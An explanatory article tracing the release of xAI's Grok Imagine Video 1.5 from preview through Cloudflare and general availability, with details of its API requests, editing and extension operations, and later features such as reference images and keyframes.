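# Grok Imagine Video 1.5: from the Cloudflare preview to general availability in xAI's API

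## Background: the model, the companies and the release stages

Grok Imagine Video 1.5 (Video 1.5) is an AI model that turns a still image and a written prompt into a short video with sound. It was developed by xAI, Elon Musk's company that makes the Grok chatbot. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has owned xAI since February 2026. xAI opened the model to outside developers as a preview in early June 2026. Developers could also reach the preview through Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that resells access to other companies' AI models. In mid-June, xAI made the model generally available and added a faster version, Video 1.5 Fast, to the Grok website and phone apps.

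### What the model takes in and returns

xAI launched Video 1.5 as an image-to-video model, which means the user supplies a picture that becomes the first frame of the clip and text that describes what happens next. A text-to-video model works from a written description alone. In reference-to-video, the user supplies pictures of a person, object or place to guide a new scene, and those pictures need not appear as its first frame.

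xAI's *Grok Imagine 1.5 Preview* (2026), the announcement that opened the model to developers, includes a worked example. The developer supplies a picture of a helmet and asks for the camera to move slowly toward its subject while embers drift across a battlefield and the helmet's crest stirs in the wind. The request specifies a ten-second clip at 720p, a widescreen frame 720 pixels high. The developer's program receives a web address for the finished clip.

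A starting image can show details that a text prompt cannot pin down, such as the exact look of a battered helmet at dusk and where the light falls on it. According to xAI, the model keeps the detail and lighting of the input frame, so the clip continues the image instead of reinterpreting it. The prompt can then cover camera movement, pacing and sound. For anything longer than a single clip, xAI suggests preparing a still for each shot, animating each still, and joining the results into a scene with a consistent look. The announcement contains no measurements of how well the model does any of this.

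xAI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026), the announcement of general availability, describes the model's sound effects, ambience and dialogue as "generated in the same pass" as the video. With a silent video model, the user has to record or generate the sound separately and then line it up with the picture, matching footsteps to feet and words to lips. A model that produces both in one pass has to get that timing right itself. The user saves a step but gives up some control, because changing the sound means generating the clip again or replacing the soundtrack in an editor.

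"Same pass" describes what the user gets and doesn't specify the architecture. The system could be a single large network or several components that run together behind one request.

### Grok Imagine and the earlier model

Grok Imagine is xAI's name for all its image and video generation, which people can use in two ways. In the Grok apps, someone types a prompt or uploads a photograph and gets a clip to watch or share. Through the Imagine API, a paid programming interface, a company's own software sends requests to xAI's models and receives the results. A video editing service, for instance, can offer Grok's clips to its customers without requiring them to use a Grok app.

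Grok Imagine began as an app feature that made six-second animations, launched in July 2025 according to the technology site Noqta's *xAI's Grok Imagine Hits 1.2 Billion Videos in a Month*. xAI opened the API on 28 January 2026. Its announcement, *Grok Imagine API* (2026), also named outside platforms carrying the models, including the model host Fal and the video company HeyGen. Grok Imagine 1.0 reached the apps a few days later. xAI called it its "biggest leap yet", according to eWeek's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies* (2026), and advertised ten-second clips, 720p resolution and much better audio.

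This earlier model is called grok-imagine-video in the API, and xAI kept selling it alongside Video 1.5. It accepts a wider range of inputs than the June announcements describe for its successor. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, lists text as the basic input, with an image, a video or both as optional additions. Users can edit a video by removing an object, swapping a prop, turning summer into winter, or animating a character with a filmed performance. The output includes dialogue, sound effects and music. Clips could last up to ten seconds in the chat apps and fifteen through the API, where developers could choose between 1,280 by 720 pixels and 854 by 480.

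Cloudflare's *Grok Imagine Video*, the reseller's page for the earlier model, lists synchronized audio, so sound was not new in Video 1.5. xAI claims that the newer model produces clearer speech that matches the picture more closely, as well as steadier motion.

Outsiders don't know how either model works internally. DeepLearning.AI noted that xAI had disclosed nothing about the earlier model's underlying technology or how the company built it. The two June announcements cover Video 1.5's inputs, claimed improvements and sample code, but not its architecture, parameter count, training data or hardware. They also leave unclear whether Video 1.5 is a further-trained version of the earlier model or a new design.

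aibestat's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5*, a page in a directory of AI tools, attributes the model to an "Aurora" engine and gives a count of the graphics processors behind it, but xAI's announcements of the model support neither claim. The Aurora name may come from still-image generation, because Noqta describes Aurora as xAI's autoregressive image model, which builds a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. Even if that description is right, it does not establish what generates the video.

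### The company and its market

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, five days after the Imagine API opened (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). The business still used the xAI name when Video 1.5 came out; its *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 12 May, list X.AI LLC as the contracting party. It became SpaceXAI in July. In October, Musk said that the next name would be SpaceXSI but gave no date, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The company's current business terms, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*, already use that name.

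One of xAI's best-known competitors withdrew from video generation between the earlier model and Video 1.5. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue the phone app, website and API for Sora, its video generator. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision to a shortage of computing power, which Sora used heavily, and to OpenAI's wish to concentrate on business products. An OpenAI spokesperson gave a similar reason in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) and added that the Sora researchers would keep working on simulated worlds, with a view to robotics.

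Within a day of OpenAI dropping Sora, Musk wrote on social media, "We are doubling down," and promised that the next Grok Imagine release would be "epic", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026). The preview of Video 1.5 followed about ten weeks later.

When xAI's new model appeared, OpenAI had closed Sora's app and website but not its API. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gave the last days as 26 April for the app and website and 24 September for the API. Some developers who had built products on the API presumably needed a replacement, and xAI's model was not the only option. The Decoder's *xAI updates Grok Imagine to 1.5* named Google's Veo and Seedance, a model from TikTok's owner ByteDance, as its competition.

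### Preview and general availability

A preview is a release of a software product that the maker opens to developers but still labels as provisional. In its terms for the Azure cloud service, Microsoft (2026) groups previews with beta versions and other pre-release features, which it offers "for optional evaluation". At general availability, the maker removes the label and offers the product for production use, meaning use in services that customers depend on.

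xAI's preview announcement does not spell out what the label meant for this model. An undated copy of xAI's business terms has a clause on "Beta Offerings", which customers use at their own risk and under separate terms. It is doubtful that the clause fits the Video 1.5 preview, though, because it also treats beta products as confidential, and xAI had announced this one on its public website.

Vercel, a web hosting company that resells xAI's models through its own gateway, calls the later release the production version "of the same generation". It advises developers to keep the preview only for software they had already tested with it, and to plan new work around the stable model.

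Developers saw little change. xAI removed the word "preview" from the model's name in its documentation and kept the same prices and rate limits (caps on how many requests a customer may send), according to the change log in Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026). The sample code in xAI's two June announcements is identical except for the model's name. This does not show whether xAI also changed the model itself.

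The phrase "generally available" applies only to the API. Users of Grok's phone app and website got Video 1.5 Fast, which xAI presents as a separate, faster version. Their timings and complaints may therefore be about a different model from the one developers buy.

### What Cloudflare does

Cloudflare's main business is a worldwide network that carries and protects internet traffic. On that network it also runs a platform for developers who want to add AI to their software. It did not develop Video 1.5. In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026) announced that the platform would give access to more than 70 models from over a dozen companies through one programming interface, paid for with one set of credits. A developer comparing video models can switch suppliers by changing a line of code, without opening an account with each. The announcement does not mention xAI, but xAI's models were in the catalogue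 by June.

Cloudflare's catalogue contains two kinds of model, according to *AI*, the overview page of its documentation. Some run on Cloudflare's own infrastructure, including openly released models such as Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Others are "proxied", which means that Cloudflare forwards each request to the company that supplies the model.

Cloudflare's documentation suggests that xAI's models are proxied. Cloudflare's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview* credits the model to xAI. The page for the earlier video model is labeled "Third-party", and Cloudflare's *Grok Imagine Image*, the page for a related still-image model, is labeled "Proxied".

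Cloudflare's *Unified Billing* explains how such a sale works. Cloudflare's gateway checks each request for credentials, the digital keys that identify whom the provider should charge. If the developer has attached a key from the provider, the gateway passes it along unchanged. If not, the gateway looks for a provider key that the developer has stored with Cloudflare. If it finds neither, Cloudflare uses its own credentials and deducts the cost from the developer's prepaid balance. Cloudflare passes on the provider's rates and takes its fee when the developer buys credits. The sample response on the listing for the Video 1.5 preview lists the key source as "Unified", which matches this last route, where the developer pays Cloudflare and needs no account with xAI.

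Cloudflare's pages are good evidence of how its customers could request a clip, but they are a second-hand source on what the model can do. For example, Cloudflare's listing for the preview describes a model that generates, edits and extends videos from text and images, in nearly the same words as its page for the earlier model. xAI's own announcement of the preview describes only animating a still image.

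## Announcements and change logs: when the model was released and what changed

xAI announced the Video 1.5 preview on 3 June 2026 and general availability on 16 June. Those are reliable dates for the announcements, but they don't mark the biggest changes for developers. At least one reseller was already producing clips with the model by 1 June. xAI added a higher resolution, new ways of starting a clip and a looser request limit only after general availability.

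### The preview: 30 May to 3 June

The earliest date connected with the model, 30 May 2026, appears in one of its names. Developers could request the preview as grok-imagine-video-1.5-preview or grok-imagine-video-1.5-2026-05-30, according to *Grok Imagine Video vs Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview*, a comparison page from AIML API, a company that resells AI models. The Context's *Grok Imagine 1.5 Shows the Real Pricing Shape of API Video* (2026), a 10 June article based on xAI's documentation, also lists the dated name.

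The dated name is an alias, a second name for the same model. AI companies often put a date in an alias so that developers can stay on one fixed version when the company switches the shorter name to newer ones. The date usually marks when the company finalized that version, which may be days before customers can use it.

Vercel also uses 30 May on its model page, which describes the preview as released on its gateway that day. But Vercel's announcement of the preview, Chitgopekar, Korman and Zheng's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 on AI Gateway* (2026), is dated 3 June. Vercel may have taken the 30 May date from xAI's alias, in which case its page is not independent evidence that anyone outside xAI could use the model that day.

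The evidence for 1 June is better. By then Runware, another reseller, had listed the model as *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview*, with four worked examples. Each example includes the full request and the web address of a finished clip, so the model was already working for Runware. Since xAI develops the model and Runware only resells it, xAI's servers were presumably processing Runware's requests two days before the public announcement.

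Other developers with xAI accounts may not have been able to do the same. AI companies sometimes give resellers early access so that their listings are ready on launch day, and Runware may have had such access.

A third reseller's listing, ModelsLab's *Grok Imagine 1.5 Preview Image To Video* (2026), has an "added" date of 2 June. The date is weaker evidence because ModelsLab may have created the entry before the model worked there. The listing also advertises text input and 1080p output, neither of which xAI offered in its preview announcement.

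For ordinary developers, 3 June is the safest release date to cite. That day, xAI described the preview as "now available" through its API, and Vercel also announced it.

### The Cloudflare listing

xAI announced on 3 June that its models were available through Cloudflare, the same date as its announcement of the preview. It posted the news on X at 22:03 UTC, or 3:03 p.m. in California, according to Basenor's *Grok Models on Cloudflare AI Gateway* (2026), an article from the newsroom of a Tesla accessories shop. Musk followed at 01:30 UTC on 4 June with a post that read, in full, "Grok on Cloudflare".

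Several reports, including LatestLY's *xAI Deepens Partnership with Cloudflare* (2026) and Noqta's *Cloudflare Partners with xAI to Bring Full Grok Model Suite* (2026), date the announcement to 4 June. Musk's post is dated 4 June in UTC, when it was still the evening of 3 June in California.

The news covered xAI's whole range of text, image, audio and video models, but it is less certain that Video 1.5 was in the first batch. Basenor's model-by-model list includes "Grok Imagine Video", the earlier model, but doesn't mention a 1.5 version. Noqta's list also omits 1.5, but Noqta later names Video 1.5 Preview among the models that Cloudflare's customers could now use. The first firm date from Cloudflare itself is 12 June, by which time the preview was in its catalogue, labelled "Third-party".

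Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026) lists dated changes to AI Gateway, the service that forwards customers' requests to other companies' models. It has no entry for the arrival of xAI's models. Entries from around that time cover a new common interface (21 May), spending limits (5 June) and more detailed request logs (12 June). The omission is a little surprising, since Cloudflare used the same log to announce DeepSeek as a new supplier in January 2025 and the speech company ElevenLabs a month later.

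One possible reason is that xAI was not a new supplier. Cloudflare's *Changelog* for Workers AI, its service for running models on its own machines, already listed Grok among the outside providers in an entry from February 2026 or earlier. According to Noqta, the new features are the breadth of the range and the option to pay for all of it through Cloudflare.

The 21 May entry also introduced the web address to which developers send requests for any model. Cloudflare's sample request for the Video 1.5 preview uses that address, so Cloudflare could have sold the preview almost two weeks before xAI announced it. But no dated page shows the preview on Cloudflare before 3 June, while Runware's examples show xAI's servers in use by 1 June. On this evidence, Cloudflare listed the preview after xAI's own API began serving it.

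Some coverage also seems to have overstated Cloudflare's role. LatestLY reported that the Grok models were "now actively running on Cloudflare's global infrastructure", and Basenor drew the same conclusion from Musk's post. The post's three words are weak evidence for that claim, and the "Third-party" label in Cloudflare's catalogue suggests otherwise.

### General availability: 16 or 17 June

Sources date general availability to 16, 17 or 18 June. xAI's announcement is dated 16 June. The company's X post about it is dated 17 June in The Tech Outlook's *xAI introduces its new image-to-video model, Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026).

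The dates differ because of time zones. xAI published the post on the evening of 16 June Pacific time, when it was already 17 June in UTC, which is seven hours ahead.

The site Tech Dev Notes, which logs changes to xAI's documentation, recorded the model's new name at 04:17 UTC on 17 June (9:17 p.m. on 16 June in California). Its previous entry was from 02:17 UTC. Entries on other days also fall at 17 minutes past the hour, which suggests that a program checks xAI's pages for changes at fixed intervals. If so, xAI probably changed the name in its documentation between 7:17 and 9:17 p.m. Pacific time.

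The 18 June date comes from news coverage. Hong, a reporter for the South Korean outlet Digital Today, based an article on a report the Japanese site Gigazine published on that date. The release date is defensible as either 16 June in xAI's local time or 17 June in UTC.

### What general availability changed

The two announcements differ more in tone than in what they offer developers. The first is a short technical notice for a model that produces clips at up to 720p, while the second is a product launch in which xAI promises better motion, physics and speech.

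xAI measures those promises against "the previous model", which most naturally means the earlier grok-imagine-video rather than the preview. The speed figures in the same announcement are for Video 1.5 Fast. xAI doesn't say in the announcement whether a developer who had used the preview for two weeks would now get a better clip from the same request.

The sample code, prices and request limits also stayed the same, which suggests that the model did too. xAI could still have replaced the model behind the name without announcing it, but none of its published material suggests that it did.

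#### The old name

Hong wrote that xAI had discontinued the preview and that developers would use the new model instead. This is true of the preview as a product. xAI no longer presents it separately, and the preview's old web address now shows the page for grok-imagine-video-1.5.

It is less clear that the old name stopped working. If xAI had switched it off, every program that used it would have failed on the night of 16 June until its developer edited the code. Companies usually avoid this by keeping the old name as an alias for the new model, and the resellers' catalogues suggest that something similar happened here. Vercel says the preview "remains in the catalog" beside the stable version. Cloudflare still listed the preview name in late July, about six weeks after general availability, with sample code that used it.

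These listings do not prove that requests under the old name succeeded, or show which model handled them, because a catalogue entry can remain after the service behind it has changed or ended. A Cloudflare customer who followed the sample code in July may have requested the model by its old name and received clips from the generally available model.

#### Promises to customers

For a business, the most valuable part of general availability is often a commitment from the supplier, such as an uptime guarantee or a notice period before it withdraws a model. xAI's announcement includes neither.

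General availability on 16 June removed the warning implied by the preview label. On 10 June, The Context's *xAI Ships Video Generation as an API, Not Another Consumer App* (2026) had cautioned that the preview's settings, stability, prices and request limits could all change, and recommended trying the model in a prototype but keeping it out of software that customers relied on. After 16 June, cautious engineering teams had less reason to hold back because xAI itself now offered the model as a finished product, but they still had no published guarantee if the service failed.

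The announcement contained more news for people who use the Grok apps. Besides Video 1.5 Fast, xAI promised three features over the following days: projects for organizing work, agents that run several prompts in parallel, and search across the user's own images and videos.

### Request limits and server regions

If each request starts one clip, a limit of 60 requests a minute lets a video editing service start one clip per second on average. A region is a location where the supplier's servers process requests. Regions affect delay, and they can matter legally to customers who must keep data in a particular part of the world.

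The figures for June come from AIML API and The Context, and the current ones from xAI's model page.

| | Earlier model, June | Video 1.5 preview, June | Video 1.5 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request limit | 70 a minute | 60 a minute | 10 a second |
| Regions, per AIML API | us-east-1 | us-east-1 | |
| Regions, per The Context | | us-east-1, us-west-2, eu-west-1 | |
| Regions, per xAI | | | us-east-1, us-west-2 |

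Ten requests a second is 600 a minute, ten times the preview's limit. The increase must have come after general availability, because Tech Dev Notes recorded the limits as unchanged when xAI renamed the model. For a company with many users, the higher limit may have mattered more than the new name. A service that receives 300 requests a minute at busy times would have had to make most of its users wait in June, but now it would use only half the limit.

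The new limit also applies per second rather than per minute. Under a limit of 60 a minute, a program might be able to send all 60 requests at once and then pause. Under a limit of ten a second, it has to spread them over at least six seconds, but it can then continue at the same rate.

Sources disagree about which regions offer the model. The Context, using xAI's documentation on 10 June, listed two regions in the United States and one in Europe. AIML API, a reseller, listed only one, in the United States. AIML API may have copied only the main region, or xAI may have changed its page between the two readings. If The Context's list was right, xAI has since stopped offering the model from European servers, and customers who need their data processed in Europe have lost that option.

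### Changes after general availability

The first documented addition came on 24 June, eight days after the launch. According to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes* (2026), xAI added 1080p to its table of supported resolutions and noted that this resolution was available only on Video 1.5 and only for clips that start from an image.

Tech Dev Notes logged a larger revision at 02:17 UTC on 1 August, the evening of 31 July Pacific time. xAI documented text-to-video and reference-to-video for Video 1.5, so developers no longer had to supply a first frame. It also switched its examples and code samples from the January model to Video 1.5. For about six weeks after general availability, developers who copied xAI's standard examples had therefore been using the January model unless they changed the model name.

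Some of the contradictions in descriptions of Video 1.5 arise because its features changed over this period. A mid-June article that calls it an image-to-video model limited to 720p and an August article that says it supports text-to-video and 1080p can both be accurate for their dates. The name grok-imagine-video-1.5 stayed the same throughout, so readers can't tell from it which features a review or listing refers to.

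xAI seems to have released another video model in the autumn. Vercel's *xAI models*, a table of everything from xAI on its gateway, includes a release dated 1 October that charges for each input image and each second of output. That is how xAI bills for video.

### The November layoffs

Over about a week in November 2026, xAI laid off around 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. The article cites people familiar with the situation and describes the cuts as covering most of the team, which implies a team of fewer than about 120. In March, when OpenAI gave up Sora, Musk had said xAI was "doubling down" on video.

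xAI still offers Video 1.5 to developers on its model page despite the layoffs. Running a finished model generally takes fewer people than building its successor, so the cuts will probably affect future versions more than the current one's availability.

xAI's release notes from the following weeks offer little further guidance. Releasebot's *xAI Release Notes* (2026), a feed that collects such notices, has no entry about Grok Imagine from 16 November to 2 December. Almost every entry concerns Grok Build, xAI's coding tool. The exception is a notice that xAI had withdrawn an older coding model, grok-build-0.1, from its API on 19 November. There is no such notice for Video 1.5 in those weeks. Nor is there any sign of new work on it, but five weeks had separated the June and July additions to its documentation, and a gap of two and a half weeks is too short to mean much.

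## Interface documents: how a request works and what generate, edit and extend mean

Developers can request a Video 1.5 clip directly from xAI or through a reseller such as Cloudflare. With xAI's API, the developer's program submits a job, checks its status until it finishes, and then downloads the result. Cloudflare reduces these steps to a single call.

Cloudflare and xAI describe three video operations (generate, edit and extend) but disagree about which of them the Video 1.5 preview could perform. The evidence supports xAI's account, in which the preview could only animate still images. Since 31 July 2026, Video 1.5 has also been able to generate video from text alone or from reference images. xAI still uses the earlier model for editing and extension.

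### A request on xAI's API

xAI and Cloudflare use the same example in their documentation, so it is possible to follow one clip along both routes. The developer supplies a still image of the Milky Way, asks for "a slow and serene time-lapse" and sets the length to 12 seconds.

xAI's *Image-to-Video* lists three ways to supply the image. The developer can give its public web address, include the image data in the request itself, or name a file already stored with xAI. xAI added the third option on 10 June 2026, a week after the preview opened, according to xAI's *Release Notes*. It suits a company that wants to animate photographs of an unreleased product without putting them on a public web page first.

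The program sends xAI's servers the image, prompt, settings, model name and a secret key that identifies the customer. xAI rejects some requests immediately, such as those with an invalid key or a model name that doesn't exist. If the request passes these checks, the server replies with a request number, but there is no clip to download yet.

*Video Generation*, xAI's main guide for developers, warns of waits of up to several minutes. A program that kept one connection open for that long could lose its clip if the connection dropped. With a request number, the program can disconnect and check on the job repeatedly later, which programmers call "polling". Each time, xAI's server reports that the job is pending, done or failed.

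This is a common design for video models. TanStack's *Video Generation*, a guide to a software library, describes the same cycle of creating a job, polling and retrieving the result for models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

When the job is done, the server's reply contains the clip's length, the model's name and a temporary web address for the video file. The program should download the file promptly. xAI's main guide doesn't specify how long the address works, but for batch jobs, which submit many requests together, the addresses stop working after an hour. A developer can avoid the deadline by asking xAI, in the original request, to save the clip to the customer's own file storage, another option xAI added on 10 June.

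If the job fails, the reply contains an error code and a short explanation. Some codes mean the developer has to fix a problem, such as an unusable image or a prompt that xAI's moderation blocked. Others mean the server was overloaded or failed, and the developer can retry the request.

Developers who built on the earlier model in the spring may need to update their polling code. The sample programs in a version of xAI's *Video Overview* from before Video 1.5 stop polling when a job is "done" or "expired", but they don't check for "failed", the status xAI now uses. A program copied from those samples would keep polling a failed job indefinitely, and changing only the model's name would not fix it.

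Many developers never write the polling loop themselves, because xAI's software kit has a single command that submits the job, polls and returns the finished clip. By default, the Python version checks every second and stops waiting after ten minutes, though the job may keep running. For long clips, the kit's separate commands for starting and checking a job are safer, because the program then has the request number and can retrieve the result later.

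### The same request through Cloudflare

Cloudflare's page for the preview reuses xAI's Milky Way image, prompt and 12-second duration. The developer's program sends these to Cloudflare with a Cloudflare access token instead of an xAI key, and names the model as xai/grok-imagine-video-1.5-preview. The sample reply gives the job's state as "Completed" and includes the finished video's URL. The developer sees no request number and does not poll for the result.

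xAI's own interface doesn't return a video straight away, so Cloudflare's software presumably submits the job, polls xAI's servers and replies once the clip is ready. If so, the developer's program has to wait on an open connection for as long as the clip takes. Vercel, whose gateway also does the polling for its customers, warns that some programs will cut the connection before the video is finished unless the developer extends their time limits. Cloudflare's customers would be wise to do the same.

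Access and billing go through Cloudflare in this example. xAI asks developers to quote the request number when they report an internal failure, but Cloudflare's sample reply doesn't include one, so a Cloudflare customer would probably have to start with Cloudflare's support team.

After general availability, requests that used the preview name probably kept working and went to the generally available model, whichever reseller they came through. Five days after the release, ToolWorthy, a directory of AI tools, reported that xAI's documentation listed the old name as an alias of the new one.

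### Generate, edit and extend

Generating means making a new clip. On xAI's API, the type of generation depends on whether the request contains only a prompt, or also includes a starting image or reference images. The clip comes with sound unless the developer asks for a silent one.

Editing means changing an existing clip with a prompt, rather than cutting or trimming it as a film editor would. According to xAI's *Video Editing*, the developer supplies a video and describes a change, and the model returns a new version of the whole clip. In xAI's example, the prompt asks for a woman in a short video to wear a red dress, with her face, hands, pose and background kept exactly as they were. The output has the same length and shape as the source.

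xAI advises developers to spell out what must stay the same, because the model keeps everything else only "as close to the source as it can". With conventional editing software, an editor who recolors a dress can leave the other pixels alone. xAI's model gives no such guarantee, so a developer who edits a clip of a real person or a branded product should check the parts that were not supposed to change. It is possible to run several edits of one source at once. xAI's example produces three versions of the same woman, with a silver necklace, a red outfit and a wide-brimmed black hat.

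Extending continues a clip from its last frame. The developer supplies the video and a prompt for what happens next, and gets back one file with the original followed by the new footage. According to xAI's *Video Extension*, the length setting covers only the new part, so extending a ten-second clip with the length set to five produces a 15-second video.

When xAI announced the preview, it suggested making longer scenes by animating a series of stills and joining the results. Extension is a different method. A developer can get closer to it with image-to-video by using the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next. But a single frame doesn't show how fast a car is moving or what someone was halfway through saying, so the motion or voice may change at the join. xAI doesn't say whether its extend operation uses anything before the last frame. If it uses only that frame, it may have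 the same problem.

xAI gives each of the three operations its own web address for requests, but the commands in its software kit are less tidy. In the version of xAI's *Video Overview* dated 6 May 2026, the Python sample for editing uses the "generate" command and adds the address of a source video. Someone who writes that a model "generates" video could therefore mean one operation or two.

### Could the preview edit and extend?

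Cloudflare describes the preview as a model that "generates, edits, and extends videos from text and image inputs". Its page also lists the parameters (settings) that a request can contain, one of which offers a choice of generate, edit or extend.

xAI described something narrower. In xAI's announcement of the preview, and again in xAI's announcement of general availability, the only use is animating a starting image. In its current documentation, xAI names the earlier model as the only one for editing and the only one for extension.

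That documentation dates from October and November, so it doesn't settle what the preview could do in June. ToolWorthy's June review reported that xAI's documentation explicitly ruled out text-to-video on Video 1.5, and the review recommended the earlier model for editing and extension. LLM Gateway, a reseller, states that the preview requires an input image. Another reseller, TTAPI, last changed its instructions for extending video on 11 June, while the preview was open, and they accept only the earlier model.

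These three sources probably relied on xAI's documentation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate tests would be. TTAPI may also not have added the preview yet. Still, they are good evidence of what xAI was telling developers at the time.

xAI's sample code for extension is harder to explain away. Before Video 1.5 came out, the sample generated a clip of a cat on a windowsill and then extended it, with the cat noticing a butterfly and leaping off. Both steps used the earlier model. xAI has since switched the first step to Video 1.5 but left the second on the earlier model. It made the change in the August revision of its examples, and it would have had little reason to stop halfway through this one if Video 1.5 could extend clips.

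#### What Cloudflare's other page suggests

The broad description may have come from Cloudflare's page for the earlier model, which uses the same phrase about generating, editing and extending. That page's parameter list offers the same three operations and gives the same choices of length, shape and size in the same order. The preview's list has a few extra entries.

The list also contains an option that xAI doesn't offer. For the earlier model, Cloudflare lists a frame size of 1920 by 1080 pixels, but xAI limits that model to 720p.

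The simplest explanation is that Cloudflare wrote one description and one parameter list for xAI's video models and reused them for the preview. This is practical for a reseller if the same software translates every video request into xAI's format, because one list can cover everything the software accepts, and xAI's servers can reject requests that a particular model doesn't support.

This is only an inference from two similar pages. xAI may instead have left editing and extension enabled in the preview without advertising them, or Cloudflare may have sent those requests to the earlier model. But some details on Cloudflare's page fit the narrower account. Cloudflare lists the preview under "Image-to-Video" and the earlier model under "Text-to-Video", and its only sample request for the preview starts from an image.

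Vercel's page for the generally available model has a similar mixture. Vercel calls Video 1.5 an image-to-video model and recommends the earlier model for prompts without an image, but the first code sample sends Video 1.5 a prompt without an image, and later instructions explain how to select editing and extension. Vercel, too, seems to have reused material written for the whole Grok video family.

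A developer could have settled the question in June by sending the preview an edit request. xAI's current list of error codes includes one for operations the chosen model doesn't support, with video editing and video extension as examples. Anyone who tries to edit a clip with Video 1.5 today should get that error.

A company that planned an editing tool in June around Cloudflare's description would probably have had to switch to the earlier model or use both. Part of the description has since become accurate, because Video 1.5 can now generate video from text.

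### The 31 July update

xAI widened the model's inputs on 31 July 2026. xAI's *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026) announced text-to-video, reference images, voice references and 1080p output. The first two were available to API customers that day, while developers who wanted voice references had to ask xAI for access.

The Grok apps had a different schedule. Text-to-video went to the website and both phone apps at once. Image and voice references were first available to US subscribers to two paid plans, SuperGrok Heavy and SuperGrok Plus, on the website and the iPhone app. xAI promised that users on all plans would get them within days.

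#### Text-to-video in two stages

The new text-to-video mode still starts from an image, which xAI's system generates from the prompt and then animates. The developer sends one request and receives one clip, without the image. xAI describes the same process for Video 1.5 Lite, a cheaper model it has since added to the API.

This may be why xAI could add text-to-video so soon after launching a model that needed an input image. It already had image generators, so it could connect one to Video 1.5, perhaps without retraining the video model.

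If the hidden still from the first stage has the wrong composition or an extra finger, the video will probably have the same fault, and the developer won't see it until the clip is finished. A developer who cares about the opening frame can run the stages separately by generating several stills, choosing the best and submitting it as an image-to-video request. The single request is more convenient for quick drafts, or for an app whose users won't want to approve a picture first.

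#### Reference images

With reference-to-video, an online furniture shop could show the same armchair in several rooms without photographing it in each of them.

The limit on reference images was seven per request on 31 July. It is now 14 for Video 1.5 and seven for the earlier model, according to xAI's *Reference-to-Video*. xAI demonstrates the higher limit with images of a woman, a room and 12 catalogue items, including a sofa, a rug, a floor lamp and a vase. In the video, the woman stands in the furnished room and welcomes the viewer to her "dream living room".

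A request can include up to 14 references, but the model may not reproduce them all faithfully. xAI recommends giving each reference one role and a fixed place in the scene, and keeping the cast small and the props still. That advice suggests the model has more trouble when many referenced people and objects move around.

Prompts refer to the images by numbered tags. The first image was number one in xAI's samples from before Video 1.5 and is now number zero. An old prompt may therefore point to the wrong image. For example, the model may take the person from the picture meant to supply the shirt. Vercel's instructions still start at one. Adding a starting frame also shifts the numbers, because the frame becomes number zero and the references begin at one.

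#### Voices

A developer can also choose characters' voices. Video 1.5 accepts up to three preset voices per request, from the same set as xAI's text-to-speech service. The developer assigns each voice to a speaker with a numbered tag in the prompt. Voices also work without reference images, although xAI still classes the request as reference-to-video.

A preset voice should help a developer make a series of scenes with the same presenter, who might otherwise sound different in every clip.

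xAI loosened access to voices within a week. Tech Dev Notes recorded on 1 August that xAI was limiting them to trusted partners in the United States. By 6 August, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), xAI listed the preset voices as generally available. Only trusted partners can supply recordings of their own, and they have to ask. xAI is less strict with its speech products. Since 1 May, developers have been able to clone a voice from a short recording for text-to-speech and spoken conversation, but most of them can't use a recording to set a voice in Video 1.5.

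### Pinned frames and keyframes

xAI has since given developers more control over what appears at particular moments. A pinned frame is an image that the clip must show at a set time. It differs from a reference image, which the model redraws to suit the scene.

In image-to-video, the starting image is a pinned first frame. Video 1.5 now also accepts a pinned last frame. If the developer supplies both, the model generates the movement from the first to the last. An estate agent could use photographs of a doorway and a window to request a camera move from the doorway to the window. If the developer supplies only the last frame, the model generates an opening that leads to it. The prompt is optional in both cases.

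Keyframes are images pinned to particular times in the clip. Each request can include up to four, and each needs a time in seconds. xAI's example is a 12-second time-lapse of an oak tree in a wheat field. The clip starts on an image of spring, passes through images of summer, autumn and winter at three, six and nine seconds, and returns to the spring image at the end. Because the first and last frames are identical, the clip can loop without a visible jump.

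xAI rounds keyframe times to the nearest third of a second, so a keyframe set for 4.1 seconds appears at 4.0. If two keyframes round to the same moment, xAI rejects the request.

A developer can fix six frames in a clip: the first, the last and four keyframes between them. If they are evenly spaced in a 15-second clip, the model has to fill three seconds between each pair. xAI advises making one still first and producing the others from it with an image editor, so that only the intended details change. In a clip showing an oak through the seasons, for example, if the tree had a different shape in each still, the model would have to change its shape as well as the season.

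xAI classifies a request with only a starting image as image-to-video. If the request also includes a last frame, keyframe or reference, it counts as reference-to-video, which has a maximum resolution of 720p instead of 1080p. A developer who adds a last frame to a 1080p request may therefore have to accept a 720p clip.

The dates of these additions are uncertain. xAI didn't mention pinned last frames or keyframes when it announced the July update, and Tech Dev Notes didn't list them in its record of the changes. They were in xAI's documentation by 13 November. xAI's release notes have an entry for the July update but none for pinned frames, keyframes or the increase from seven reference images to 14.

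### Which descriptions are out of date

Several pages still describe the model as it was before these changes. TanStack lists Video 1.5 as "image-to-video only", and Runware describes it as working from a single starting image. ToolWorthy says the model doesn't support text-to-video, which was accurate in June but is now wrong. xAI's July announcement is out of date on the number of reference images.

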